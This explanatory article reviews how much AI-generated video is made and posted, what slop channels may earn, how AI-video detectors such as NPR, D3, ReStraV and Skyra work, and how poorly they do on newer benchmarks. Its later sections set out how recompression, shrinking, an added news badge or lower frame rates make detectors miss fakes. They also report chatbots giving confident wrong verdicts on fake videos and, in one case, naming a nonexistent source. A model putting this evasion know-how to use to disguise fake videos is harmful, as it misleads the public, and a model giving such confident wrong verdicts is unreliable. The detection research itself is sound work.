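A student team at the same university has started on that. *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok*, by Ye, Mehta and colleagues, uses random TikTok videos from before and after AI video became common. For several hundred of them, it compares the uploader's tags, TikTok's own labels and the results of a separate detector. The earlier videos are a sensible check on the detector, because anything it flags there is probably a mistake. The abstract gives no figure for prevalence. A sample of a few hundred could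 only estimate the AI-made share of uploads to within a few percentage points, and it would reveal little about views, since most of the videos in it will have had very few.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate the number of AI video clips generated worldwide in 2026 at between 6.2 billion and 9.5 billion. They recorded 3.3 million public videos on Sora's feed over 54 days before it closed, tracked a counter on the website of the video company HeyGen, and added figures that six other providers had disclosed. One of those providers, xAI's Grok Imagine, accounts for about 3.8 billion clips, so the total depends heavily on a single company's number.

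For comparison, YouTube's 20 million uploads a day come to about 7.3 billion a year, so people generate roughly as many AI clips as they upload videos to YouTube. Makers throw away many of these clips, join others together, send some privately to friends and post the rest across many apps, so AI clips don't necessarily make up half of new YouTube videos. Coignion and colleagues were estimating environmental impact, for which a discarded clip matters as much as a popular one.

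### The $117 million estimate

Most AI posts in search results come from accounts that post little else. In the AI Forensics study of June 2025, 121 of the 140 different AI videos on TikTok, or 86%, came from accounts whose ten latest posts all consisted of AI images. Only nine came from accounts that mainly posted ordinary material. The researchers call the dedicated accounts "agentic AI accounts", but they classify accounts only by what they post, so they cannot tell an automated system from a person using a generator heavily, though either is closer to a business than a hobby.

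The best-known estimate of what AI-made video earns is for YouTube. For its 2025 report, Kapwing examined the 100 top trending channels in every country, about 15,000 in all. It found 278 channels that posted only AI slop, which together had more than 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and estimated earnings of about $117 million a year (Down, 2025, *Going down the tubes*, *The Guardian*).

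The 278 channels are 1.9% of those checked. Their 63 billion all-time views are fewer than Shorts alone gets in eight hours, based on the average of about 200 billion views a day that Mohan has given. These figures are a minimum for AI video on YouTube, since they leave out smaller channels and those that mix AI with other material, but they are another reason to doubt that a fifth of what people watch there is AI-generated.

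AI channels were more common among newcomers. *The Repost #08* (2025), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, cited a *Guardian* analysis that found nearly 10% of the world's fastest-growing YouTube channels in August 2025 posted only AI content, though Kapwing dates the underlying figures to July.

Kapwing took its earnings estimates from Social Blade, a website that tracks channel statistics, and did not see actual payments. Social Blade multiplies a channel's views by a low and a high rate of pay and publishes the range, and Kapwing used the midpoint. The channel with the highest estimate was Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel with over 500 videos of a realistic monkey in human situations. It had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, or about $2.05 per 1,000 views. The rate for all 278 channels is about $1.86.

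That rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Social Blade has long used a range of $0.25 to $4 per 1,000 views, which would put the same 278 channels' earnings between about $14 million and $220 million. Shorts pay far less than longer videos, and creators have commonly reported earning only a few cents per 1,000 Shorts views. At five cents, Bandar Apna Dost's 2.07 billion views would have brought in about $104,000, not $4.25 million. Advertisers also pay much less to reach viewers in India or Pakistan than in the United States.

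Some of the channels may earn nothing from YouTube. Kapwing said only that they could be making millions if they ran advertisements, and YouTube can refuse to pay for mass-produced videos. YouTube has since shut down 16 AI channels. Some views may also be fake, as AI Forensics noted signs of artificially inflated growth at some of the leading AI channels in May 2025.

The $117 million estimate covers only advertising on YouTube, so it leaves out any income from other sources. The South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom, which had 2.02 billion views on about 140 videos, also appeared to link to the retailer Coupang for a commission on sales. Bandar Apna Dost also posts on Instagram and Facebook. Still, many slop channels rely on short clips, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

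### What creators say they earn

Individual creators' accounts of their earnings are hard to check. A 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines said in August 2025 that he had made $9,000 in one month from AI cartoons of kittens, according to the "Over 20% of YouTube" article. He would have needed about 4.5 million views at $2 per 1,000, or 180 million at five cents per 1,000. Either is possible for a popular channel. But people who earn a lot are more likely to talk about it than people who earn little, so such accounts are weak evidence of what a typical poster earns.

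AI Forensics has better evidence for TikTok. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 accounts from 13 August to 13 September 2025. They chose accounts that posted AI content and found most of them through TikTok's For You feed, so the study cannot show how common such accounts are. The accounts posted 43,798 items in the month, about four a day each. Some averaged 11 a day, and one posted 70 in a single day. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts had opened in the first months of 2025.

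AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that these posts drew 4.5 billion views, an average of about 100,000 each. TikTok paid for few of them, because only 129 of the 354 accounts had enough followers to join its payment scheme and only 13% of those accounts' posts met its conditions. One condition is that a video must last at least a minute, and a single generated clip is shorter than that.

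Many account holders looked for other sources of income by promoting health supplements, AI tools and online courses, seeking sponsorship, or selling merchandise with AI designs. Some built their accounts around a single invented character, in the style of a human influencer, possibly to attract sponsors.

404 Media's *inside the world of tiktok spammers* describes people who sell them templates, stock clips, AI voice tools, ready-made accounts, cheap video editing and advice on what goes viral. Some tool companies advertise that customers will earn much more from their videos than they spend making them. Few posts qualified for payment from TikTok, so some of these sellers may be earning more than their customers.

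### Why bulk posting pays

If a video earns five cents per 1,000 views, a 15-second clip made at Google's price of $1.04 needs about 21,000 views to cover its cost, and one made at Vidu's lowest price, around 19 cents, needs about 3,800. At the rate of $2 per 1,000 views used in Kapwing's estimate, they would need about 520 and 95 views, respectively.

Most uploads will not reach the higher targets. On YouTube, a video with a few thousand views is in the top 10%, so the profit has to come from rare hits. A clip with 64 million views, like the most popular one in the AI Forensics search study, would earn about $3,200 at five cents per 1,000 views, enough to pay for about 3,000 more clips at Google's price.

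Bulk posters also save by reusing material. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described more than two dozen channels that duplicated one another's content and posted in sync. Kapwing found that many of Bandar Apna Dost's videos were variations on the same scenes.

Generators cost much the same everywhere, and a creator's pay depends mainly on where the viewers live, so an income that would be small in New York can be a good wage in a poorer country. This may be one reason why Pakistan had 20 AI slop channels among its top 100 and Egypt had 14, compared with nine in the United States. It cannot be the only one, because South Korea, a rich country, had 11, and those channels drew more views than any other country's AI slop channels.

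## How detection software examines a video

YouTube has not explained how its detector works, but academic researchers describe theirs in detail. Most of these detectors take some frames from a video, compute measurements from them, and combine the measurements into one score for how likely the video is to be AI-generated. The designs differ in what they measure, and each relies on some flaw or by-product that today's generators leave in a video but later generators may not.

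Many detectors examine only a small sample, such as the first eight frames or two seconds of footage. That may be enough for a single generated clip, but in a ten-minute video that mixes generated shots with archive film, the sample can contain none of the generated shots.

### From a score to a verdict

To turn a score into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software calls a video AI-generated. Suppose a detector scores ten videos from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious videos. The five AI-generated ones score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. The five real ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The errors then depend on the threshold:

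| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% (5 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) | 70% |
| 0.50 | 80% (4 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) | 80% |
| 0.65 | 60% (3 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) | 80% |

Recall is the share of AI-generated videos that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of real videos that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on AI-generated videos and its accuracy on real videos, so a detector that gives every video the same verdict gets 50%.

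No threshold in this example avoids both kinds of error, because one real video scores higher than two of the AI-generated ones. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, whatever the threshold. It is the chance that a random AI-generated video scores higher than a random real one. The ten videos make 25 pairs of one AI-generated video and one real one, and the AI-generated video scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 88%. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most AI video if its threshold is too high. In *EA-Swin* (2026), one version of a detector had an AUC of 91% on clips from Runway's Gen-4 but a recall of only 30%.

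Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead. In *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of their detector, ReStraV, and two had the same accuracy, 94%. One wrongly flagged about 20% of real videos and the other about 6%. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on real videos and on AI-generated ones, was 89% and 94%. The difference in false alarms hardly affected ordinary accuracy because, judging from the figures, the test seems to have contained about five AI-generated videos for each real one, although the paper calls it balanced.

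These measures don't give the chance that a flagged video is AI-generated, because that also depends on how common AI video is. If 20 videos in 1,000 are AI-generated, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate will flag 16 of them and 49 real ones.

The false positive rate can also vary between sources of real video. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several simple detectors so that each flagged 5% of the real clips in one collection. At the same thresholds, each detector flagged 15% or more of the real clips in at least one other collection. Resetting the threshold on real clips from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer AI-generated clips.

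### Traces in single frames

The simplest detectors score some of a video's frames as separate pictures and average the results. Many look for traces of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full-size picture. In its most basic form, upsampling copies each value into a block of two by two pixels. Later layers of the network alter the copies, but they apply the same operation across the whole picture, so the four pixels stay related in a way that pixels from a camera are not.

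*Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector based on this effect, called NPR, for "neighbouring pixel relationships". It divides a picture into blocks of two by two pixels and subtracts the first pixel in each block from all four. A block with brightness values of 120, 121, 119 and 124 becomes 0, 1, −1 and 4. This removes most of what the picture shows but keeps the fine pattern. A small neural network then learns which patterns come from a generator.

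NPR relies on every generator upsampling near the end of its process, and on the pattern this leaves surviving until someone checks the file. Compressing or resizing a video can damage such fine detail, and a generator that enlarges its pictures differently may leave another pattern. In tests by Ma, Xue and colleagues (*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, 2026), a version of NPR trained on one video generator recognised that generator's clips perfectly but did worse than guessing on clips from two others.

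Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) offer an explanation for such failures in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. They examined a network that other researchers had trained to tell real photographs from the output of ProGAN, an older image generator. It correctly classified 99.6% of real photographs but flagged only 3% of the pictures from a newer diffusion model. The network had learned to recognise ProGAN's traces and classified everything else as real. A "real" result from such a detector therefore means only that it found none of the traces it had learned to recognise.

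The detector UnivFD starts with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions to match images with text. CLIP converts a picture into 768 numbers. UnivFD compares those numbers with the ones for a set of known real and generated pictures, and gives the new picture the label of its closest match. A second version multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because OpenAI did not train CLIP to spot fakes, its numbers are not tied to one generator's traces. But UnivFD assumes that pictures from different generators resemble one another in CLIP's numbers more than they resemble photographs. That may become less true as generators improve.

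Newer video detectors still depend too heavily on traits of particular generators. In *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a trained detector's internal measurements to guess which of ten generators had made a clip. With five example clips from each generator, the guesses were right 74% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they changed the training to discourage this dependence, the figure fell to 43% and recall on unseen generators rose by about ten percentage points. But when they instead disrupted the measurements that best identified the generator, recall fell, so some of those measurements also help to tell AI-generated video from real video.

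### Changes from frame to frame

Every frame of a clip can look right while the movement is wrong, so other detectors compare frames over time. Training a network on videos does not guarantee that it will learn to do this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoF*, trained four standard video-recognition networks to detect AI video and found that they had learned to recognise pictures and mostly ignored movement. The networks did no better than guessing at detecting that the frames of real videos had been shuffled, which ruins the movement but leaves each picture intact. They were right 72–94% of the time on clips made by repeating one frame of an AI-generated video, which contain no movement.

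Ma and colleagues also found that traces in single frames vary between generators. Plots of the fine repeating patterns in the frames showed parallel slashes for one generator and bright spots for another. Their detector, DeCoF, is designed to remove such traces before it compares frames. It uses CLIP to convert each of the first eight frames into numbers, and a small network learns to tell real sequences from generated ones. They chose CLIP because they expected it to discard fine pixel traces, but Ojha and colleagues had chosen the same version partly because they expected it to keep them. DeCoF may therefore be detecting these traces as well as movement.

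DeCoF assumes that generated frames are slightly inconsistent with one another, such as when a still background shifts. This was reasonable in early 2024, when many video generators were image generators with extra parts to link the frames. Current generators process all the frames of a clip together, which should reduce these inconsistencies.

D3, by Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that generated movement is too smooth. Its name stands for "detection by difference of differences". The software takes up to two seconds of video at eight frames a second and uses an existing image model to convert each frame k into a list of numbers, F(k). With Δt as the time between frames, it computes how fast the video is changing and how much that speed itself changes:

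speed(k) = distance between F(k) and F(k + 1) ÷ Δt

change(k) = [speed(k) − speed(k − 1)] ÷ Δt

The final score is the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how widely they vary. If Δt is 1, a real clip with speeds of 2, 5, 1 and 4 has changes of 3, −4 and 3. A generated clip with speeds of 3, 3, 4 and 3 has changes of 0, 1 and −1, which vary much less, so D3 would be more likely to flag it as generated.

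D3 needs no AI-generated videos for training, but a person still has to choose the threshold for labeling a video as generated. The supplement to *D3* lists two weak points, completely static videos and chaotic sequences of unrelated pictures. D3 might therefore mislabel a real recording of a parked car as generated, and it could miss generated videos with convincingly irregular movement.

### ReStraV: measuring how sharply a clip bends

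ReStraV measures the direction of change as well as its size. The idea comes from the "perceptual straightening" hypothesis in neuroscience, which proposes that the brain represents a natural scene so that its changes follow a straighter path, making the next moment easier to predict. Internò and colleagues expected an image model trained on natural pictures to do something similar for real video, but not for generated video.

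The software takes 24 frames spread evenly over two seconds and shrinks each one to 224 by 224 pixels. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, converts each frame into a vector, which here is a list of 75,648 numbers. A vector of two numbers marks a point on a map, and these longer vectors mark points in a space with many more directions. The whole clip becomes a path through 24 points. If zᵢ is the point for frame i, the step to the next frame is

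Δzᵢ = zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ

and the bend between that step and the one after it is the angle

θᵢ = arccos[ (Δzᵢ · Δzᵢ₊₁) ÷ (‖Δzᵢ‖ × ‖Δzᵢ₊₁‖) ]

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two steps and adding the results, and the double bars mean the length of a step. At an angle of 0° the path goes straight on, at 90° it makes a right-angled turn, and at 180° it goes back the way it came.

Suppose two numbers give each frame's position on a map, with the first frame at (0, 0) and the second at (3, 0). The first step is then (3, 0). If the third frame is at (6, 1), the second step is (3, 1), and the angle between the two steps is arccos(9 ÷ 9.49), or about 18°. If the third frame is at (2, 2), the second step is (−1, 2), and the angle is arccos(−3 ÷ 6.71), or about 117°. ReStraV would treat the second path as more typical of a generated clip.

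Internò and colleagues tried 14 models for converting frames into vectors. DINOv2 separated real from generated video best, and the paths traced by its vectors bent about 45° more on average for generated clips than for real ones. With raw pixel values, the two groups overlapped heavily. Models that imitate human vision also did badly, because they straightened the paths of real and generated clips alike.

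Even in real footage, the path from one frame's vector to the next is far from straight. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) reports an average angle of 103° between successive steps for DINOv2 on DAVIS, a standard collection of real videos. Small random differences between frames can produce angles this large. If nothing in a scene moves but each frame's vector contains some independent random variation, the average angle will be about 120°, because a deviation in one frame is added to the step into that frame and subtracted from the step out of it. A real video with very little movement could therefore look suspicious.

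ReStraV summarises each clip in 21 numbers: the first seven step lengths, the first six angles, and the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each. A small neural network, trained on half of a collection of 100,000 videos, converts these into a score. The whole process takes about a twentieth of a second per video on an ordinary graphics card.

Surprisingly, the angles in real clips were smaller on average but varied more. The researchers suggest that real footage mostly changes steadily but sometimes turns sharply, perhaps at a cut. This fits D3's premise that real video is more irregular, so the two methods contradict each other less than they first seem to.

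In a separate test, the researchers used no trained network. They paired each real clip with a generated one that began with the same frame, and picked the clip with the larger average angle as the fake. This was right for 95–99% of pairs, depending on the generator. But choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, because it requires no threshold.

Some of ReStraV's success on other tests may come from differences in frame rate. It needs 24 frames from two seconds of video, but a clip that runs at eight frames a second has only 16, so the software uses some of them twice. A repeated frame produces a step of zero length. In several test collections, most generated clips run at around eight frames a second and most real ones at 30, so the software can tell them apart by repeated frames alone. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip in one collection at eight frames a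 second, the software had to repeat frames in the real clips too, and its AUC fell from 85% to 60%.

Other motion-based detectors have a related weakness. Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026), in *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*, found that generated clips in commonly used test collections move less than real ones. When they used a collection without that difference, all four leading detectors they examined did little better than guessing. A detector that analyses frequency patterns still worked well.

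ReStraV's premise would fail if generators learned to produce paths as straight as those of real video. Internò and colleagues accept that a developer could deliberately train a generator to do this, and suggest using several detectors together, which would be harder to fool. DINOv2 is public, so a developer could measure the bend during training and penalise it. ReStraV also ignores the direction of time, so a clip of a broken cup reassembling itself has essentially the same angles as one of the cup breaking.

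### What a detector can learn by accident

The problem with frame rates is an example of a shortcut, a difference between the real and generated videos in a collection that has nothing to do with how the pictures were made. Shortcuts can also exist in the structure of a file. To save space, most video files store some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and they record which frames are which. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that counting these frame types, without examining the pictures, separated real clips from generated ones almost perfectly in one large collection. The real clips were much longer and had a different frame rate.

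Detectors can also use picture quality as a shortcut. According to *Real Data Lies*, the real and generated clips used for training usually differ in quality, and testing on similar real clips then makes detectors seem better at recognising unseen generators than they are. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) instead try to steer training towards the traces that matter for detection. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared several sets of measurements on two video collections, and only those from the *Seeing What Matters* detector stayed reliable on both.

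### Traces of the decoder

A generator's encoder and decoder together are called a VAE, short for variational autoencoder. In the common design, the decoder makes the first frame on its own and the rest in groups of four. *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, November 2026) showed that this grouping leaves a faint trace. Picture quality varies slightly with a frame's position in its group, so it rises and falls in a regular rhythm that viewers can't see. A camera records frames one at a time, so its footage has no such groups.

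To find the rhythm, the software uses a publicly available VAE to compress and rebuild a stretch of 13 frames, and measures how much the rebuilt frames differ from the originals. It then moves the starting point forward by one frame and repeats the process, for 24 starting points in all. Some frames are harder to rebuild because of what they show, so the software subtracts each frame's average error. For starting point k, the result is

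r(k) = average of [ e(k, j) − ē(k + j) ] ÷ Ē

Here e(k, j) is the error in frame j of the stretch, ē(k + j) is the average error for that frame across every stretch that includes it, and Ē is the overall average error. When the VAE's groups line up with the groups in a generated video, the frames are easier to rebuild and r(k) drops. With groups of four, this happens at every fourth starting point. In a typical real clip, r(k) stays nearly flat.

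Control tests support the explanation. The rhythm appeared when Sun and colleagues passed real clips through a VAE, but not when they used ordinary video compression. Cutting the first two frames from a clip moved the rhythm by two frames, as expected.

The rhythm is easier to find in a large group of clips than in one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, the test caught 34% of clips from a typical generator. The rhythm is weaker when little moves on screen. Shrinking the video, compressing it heavily or changing its frame rate can also hide it. Sun and colleagues therefore treat a strong rhythm as evidence of AI, but do not treat a weak one as evidence that a video is real. When they combine the test with another detector, the rhythm can raise the score but not lower it.

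Sun and colleagues argue that developers have no reason to remove a trace that viewers can't see. They may gain one if platforms start using the trace to label videos. Developers may also change their decoders for other reasons, and some already use groups of eight frames. The test shows only that a decoder has processed a video, so it might wrongly flag real footage that someone has run through an AI editing tool.

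The same effect can keep detectors from learning shortcuts in training. The researchers pass a real clip through a VAE, label the rebuilt copy as generated, and then process both versions identically. The two have the same subject, length, frame rate and file format, so a detector can learn to tell them apart only by what the VAE changed.

### Asking a language model

Multimodal language models accept pictures or video as well as text, so a user can ask one whether a clip is real. *Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models available in 2025 this way and found that they were often right less than 60% of the time. Most missed subtle faults, and some mistook compression or motion blur for signs of AI.

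BusterX++, an earlier model for detecting AI-generated video, explains its verdicts in words. Li and colleagues, who built a competing model called Skyra, say that BusterX++ mostly describes picture quality and lighting and neglects impossible events. To train Skyra, they had people compare AI-generated clips with similar real ones and mark each visible fault, such as an object that vanishes or a person whose face changes, noting its type, its time and where it appeared in the picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned these notes into step-by-step explanations, and the researchers trained Skyra, a smaller model, to produce similar ones.

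In a second stage of training, Skyra received points for its answers:

total = 0.8 × accuracy points + 0.2 × checking points

The model earned one accuracy point for a correct verdict and none for missing a fake, and it lost 0.2 of a point for calling a real video fake. When the researchers penalised both errors equally, the model drifted towards calling everything fake. One fault is enough to show that a video is fake, but the model has to rule out every possible fault to call it real.

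Skyra relies on generated videos having faults that a person could see. Its annotators already struggled to find any in some of the best clips, so this approach becomes less reliable as generators improve. Skyra also examines only 16 low-resolution frames from each video, or about one a second in a 15-second clip, so it could miss a brief or small fault.

Skyra's explanations also need checking, because the points it earned for inspecting a video depended on how many places it inspected, up to three, regardless of whether the faults it described were real. It gives a time and position for each fault, so a person can look at that part of the video and decide whether the fault is there.

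## How often detection software is wrong

In published tests, AI video detectors range from giving about one wrong verdict in 40 to doing no better than guessing. Much of that gap comes from which videos the researchers chose for training and testing, so a score means little without knowing roughly how they chose them.

### The highest scores

*EA-Swin*, a paper from February 2026, reports one of the best results. Its detector uses V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, to convert a clip into numbers, and a smaller network learns which patterns in the numbers go with AI-generated video. The researchers collected about 127,000 videos, roughly half of them real, and trained the network on clips from ten generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3. They tested it on 15 other groups of AI clips, including some from Seedance, Hailuo and Runway's Gen-4. The detector classified 97.4% of the test clips correctly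 and caught 96.5% of the AI-generated ones. The test had about as many real clips as generated ones, so these figures imply that it mislabeled just under 2% of the real clips as AI-generated.

The researchers also retrained older detectors on the same videos. DeMamba, which looks for small inconsistencies within and between frames, came closest at 92.2%. ForgeLens, a detector for AI-generated pictures, scored 88.2% overall but caught only 17.5% of the Gen-4 clips. ReStraV, which measures how sharply a neural network's representation of a clip changes direction from frame to frame, scored 68.0%. D3 flagged almost every video, real or generated, so it was right about half the time.

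EA-Swin missed about one in seven clips from a generator called Mochi. In a separate test, its accuracy fell to 93.1% with heavy compression and 91.6% with added noise.

Some of the "unseen" generators were closely related to ones in the training set. For example, the researchers trained on Kling 2 and Pika 1 but counted other versions of Kling and Pika as unseen. This overlap probably did little to improve the results, because the detector did just as well on Seedance and Hailuo, which were not closely related to any generator in the training set.

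The real clips in the test are a bigger concern because they came from the same collections as the real clips in the training set, while the AI clips came from other sources. The detector may have partly learned to recognize those collections, so its 2% false positive rate may not hold for other real video, such as a flood filmed on an old phone.

### Seven detectors on crisis footage

In August 2026, Liang, Ma and colleagues introduced RA-Bench, a test that removes many of these differences, in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They collected 675 public videos of wars, disasters, accidents, elections and similar events, many from government accounts. They cut the videos into scenes, had volunteers review them, and kept 1,830 real clips of 3 to 15 seconds.

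Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, wrote a description of each clip. The researchers gave that description and the clip's first frame to nine generators, and each generated a continuation. Four of the generators were open-source and five were commercial, including Kling, Runway and Seedance 2.0. For example, the generated versions of a real clip of a rocket on its launch pad open on the same picture as the original. This imitates a common trick on social media, turning a photograph of a real event into a false video. The commercial generators' safety filters blocked about 400 requests, which left 16,056 generated clips.

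The researchers compressed the real and generated clips in the same format, removed the sound and varied the length of the generated clips. They kept each generator's own resolution and frame rate, which left a few accidental clues, but the detectors still did badly.

Liang and colleagues tested seven existing detectors on RA-Bench without training them on any of its clips. CNNSpot, NPR, UnivFD and ForgeLens examine single frames, while DeCoF, D3 and ReStraV compare frames over time. In earlier public tests, their AUCs ranged from 67.6% to 98.6%. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3% depending on the generator, where guessing would score 50%. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the detector usually gave the real clip a more suspicious score than the fake one.

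A platform could not fix a detector like D3 by reversing its verdicts. D3's AUC averaged 35% on clips from commercial generators but 54% on clips from open-source ones, so the reversal would improve its results on the first group and worsen them on the second.

The researchers then set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips. On average, the seven detectors caught 6.7% of the clips from open-source generators and 4.4% of those from commercial ones. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would catch 5%. ForgeLens did best, but caught fewer than one in ten of the commercial clips.

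Public rankings were little help in choosing a detector. UnivFD ranked second of six detectors in the earlier test but sixth on RA-Bench, while NPR rose from sixth to third. No detector was best on all nine generators.

Liang and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the low scores. Detectors that look at only eight frames might miss a brief fault, but moving half of those frames to the moment of greatest change raised the average AUC by only one point. The clips might also have been unusually good by chance, so the researchers generated two more sets with the open-source models, starting from different random noise. The average AUC for each generator changed by about one point at most.

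### Language models and chatbots

General-purpose models that accept video did somewhat better, but were still too inaccurate to rely on. The best one Liang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of about 63%. It caught just over half of the generated clips and wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the real ones. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 54% on clips from Seedance 2.0 to 75% on clips from the open-source generator LTX.

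OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made almost the opposite errors, wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of real clips but catching only 3–4% of generated ones. When the researchers asked it for a score instead of a verdict, it rated generated clips as more suspicious than their real counterparts 62% of the time. The model therefore picked up some evidence, but its threshold for calling a clip AI-generated was far too high.

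The wording of the question also mattered. The smallest model in the test, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, flagged 20% of the generated clips when the researchers asked for a simple verdict and 98% when they asked it to assess several aspects of the video first. Its balanced accuracy stayed close to guessing either way, so the higher rate was not an improvement.

Gemini was also worse at detecting the clips that fooled people. It caught 34% of the 633 generated clips that five reviewers had all judged to be real, compared with 50% of clips from a similar mix of generators. A platform that used Gemini as a second opinion would therefore get less help with the clips its reviewers are most likely to miss.

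In January 2026, Ma and colleagues published similar results for 11 older models that answer questions about pictures, as part of a large benchmark called AIGVDBench. Most were right 50–58% of the time on clips from commercial generators, and one reached 75%. That model was right only 52% of the time on clips from open-source generators, so it probably could not tell real video from generated video.

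Many people ask ordinary chatbots whether a video is AI-generated. *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026), a January entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, reports a test of three chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard's analysts made 20 Sora videos based on false claims and removed the visible watermark with a free online tool. They asked each chatbot whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated, for a total of 40 tests per chatbot. xAI's Grok failed 38, ChatGPT failed 37 and Gemini failed 31.

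When the videos still had their watermark, Gemini identified every one, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the tests and Grok failed 30%. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, Grok attributed one watermarked clip to "Sora News", which does not exist. The chatbots seldom warned that they could not do the task reliably. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

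The NewsGuard test was small, and The Decoder could only guess which versions of the chatbots the analysts had used. As reported, the test included no real videos, so it does not show how often the chatbots would mistake real footage for AI-generated video. Still, its results for ChatGPT agree well with those for GPT-5.5 on RA-Bench. A person who asks a chatbot about a fake clip is quite likely to get a confident wrong answer.

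Researchers have also trained language models specifically to detect AI video. On RA-Bench, BusterX++ labeled nearly everything real and caught only 4–9% of each generator's clips. The two versions of Skyra, which looks for visible faults, scored much higher, with balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 69.5%, but part of that performance came from a clue unrelated to the pictures.

### Skyra and the five-second clips

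Liang and colleagues found that one version of the detector Skyra caught 34% of clips from the generator Wan 2.2 when the clips varied in length. It caught 96% when the researchers generated the same scenes at a fixed length of about five seconds.

Skyra receives a timestamp in seconds with each frame. Its detection rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for clips that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds than for other clips. To find out whether the pictures or the timestamps caused this difference, researchers kept the same frames in the same order but replaced the timestamps with frame numbers. The difference almost disappeared, and the balanced accuracies of the two versions of Skyra fell to 54.4% and 54.9%.

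The likely cause is Skyra's training data, in which a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was a clue to whether a clip was real or generated. Many generators produce clips of a fixed length, so this clue can work in one test and fail in another. Relying on it could also cause the software to label genuine footage as generated if someone has trimmed it to five seconds.

With numbered frames and no timestamps, one version of Skyra wrongly flagged 45% of real clips and the other flagged 51%. The model seems to have had little other information for judging whether a clip was real.

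### After someone shares the clip

A clip on TikTok or YouTube is rarely the file the generator produced. The app compresses it again, and other people may shrink it, repost it or add graphics. Liang and colleagues imitated these changes on 150 of the real clips and their generated counterparts, treating both sets identically. The table shows the average recall of Skyra and BusterX++, with Skyra's two versions each tested with timestamps and with frame numbers.

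| Treatment | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Compressed again in two formats | 29.9% |
| Compressed again, with a made-up news badge added | 14.0% |
| Compressed again and reduced to half size | 7.9% |
| All of these, plus a frame rate of 8 a second | 1.4% |

The models came to label almost all clips as real. After the full treatment, BusterX++ correctly labeled every real clip but detected only 0.2% of the generated ones.

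The effect of the badge is especially worrying because it changed nothing about the scene. With it, the models classified more of both the real and the fake clips as real. Anyone can add a badge in a free editing app, and people who make false news clips have an obvious reason to do so.

Major platforms don't cut most videos to eight frames a second, so 1.4% is probably too pessimistic for a typical upload. But they routinely compress and shrink videos, and those two steps were enough to bring recall below 8%.

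The same treatment affected the seven older detectors less, because their performance was already close to chance. Their average AUC fell from 51.4% to 47.3%. ForgeLens fell from 61.6% to 35.6%, while DeCoF and D3 improved slightly.

### Why the tests disagree

The same detector can score very differently from one test to another. This table gives the AUCs of three detectors.

| Detector | Earlier public test | Retrained for *EA-Swin*, unseen generators | RA-Bench, commercial generators |
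|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 92.9% | 97.1% | 58.7% |
| ReStraV | 98.6% | 77.5% | 54.9% |
| NPR | 67.6% | 88.6% | 50.9% |

Training explains part of the difference. For AIGVDBench, which supplied the earlier scores for ForgeLens and NPR, Ma and colleagues trained each detector on clips from one open-source generator, Open-Sora. They then tested it on clips from 31 generators, with real and generated video compressed the same way. Nearly every detector scored close to perfect on Open-Sora clips. On the 11 commercial systems, the average AUC ranged from 52% for NPR to 94% for Effort, another detector for AI-generated pictures. NPR did much better when the *EA-Swin* researchers trained it on ten generators.

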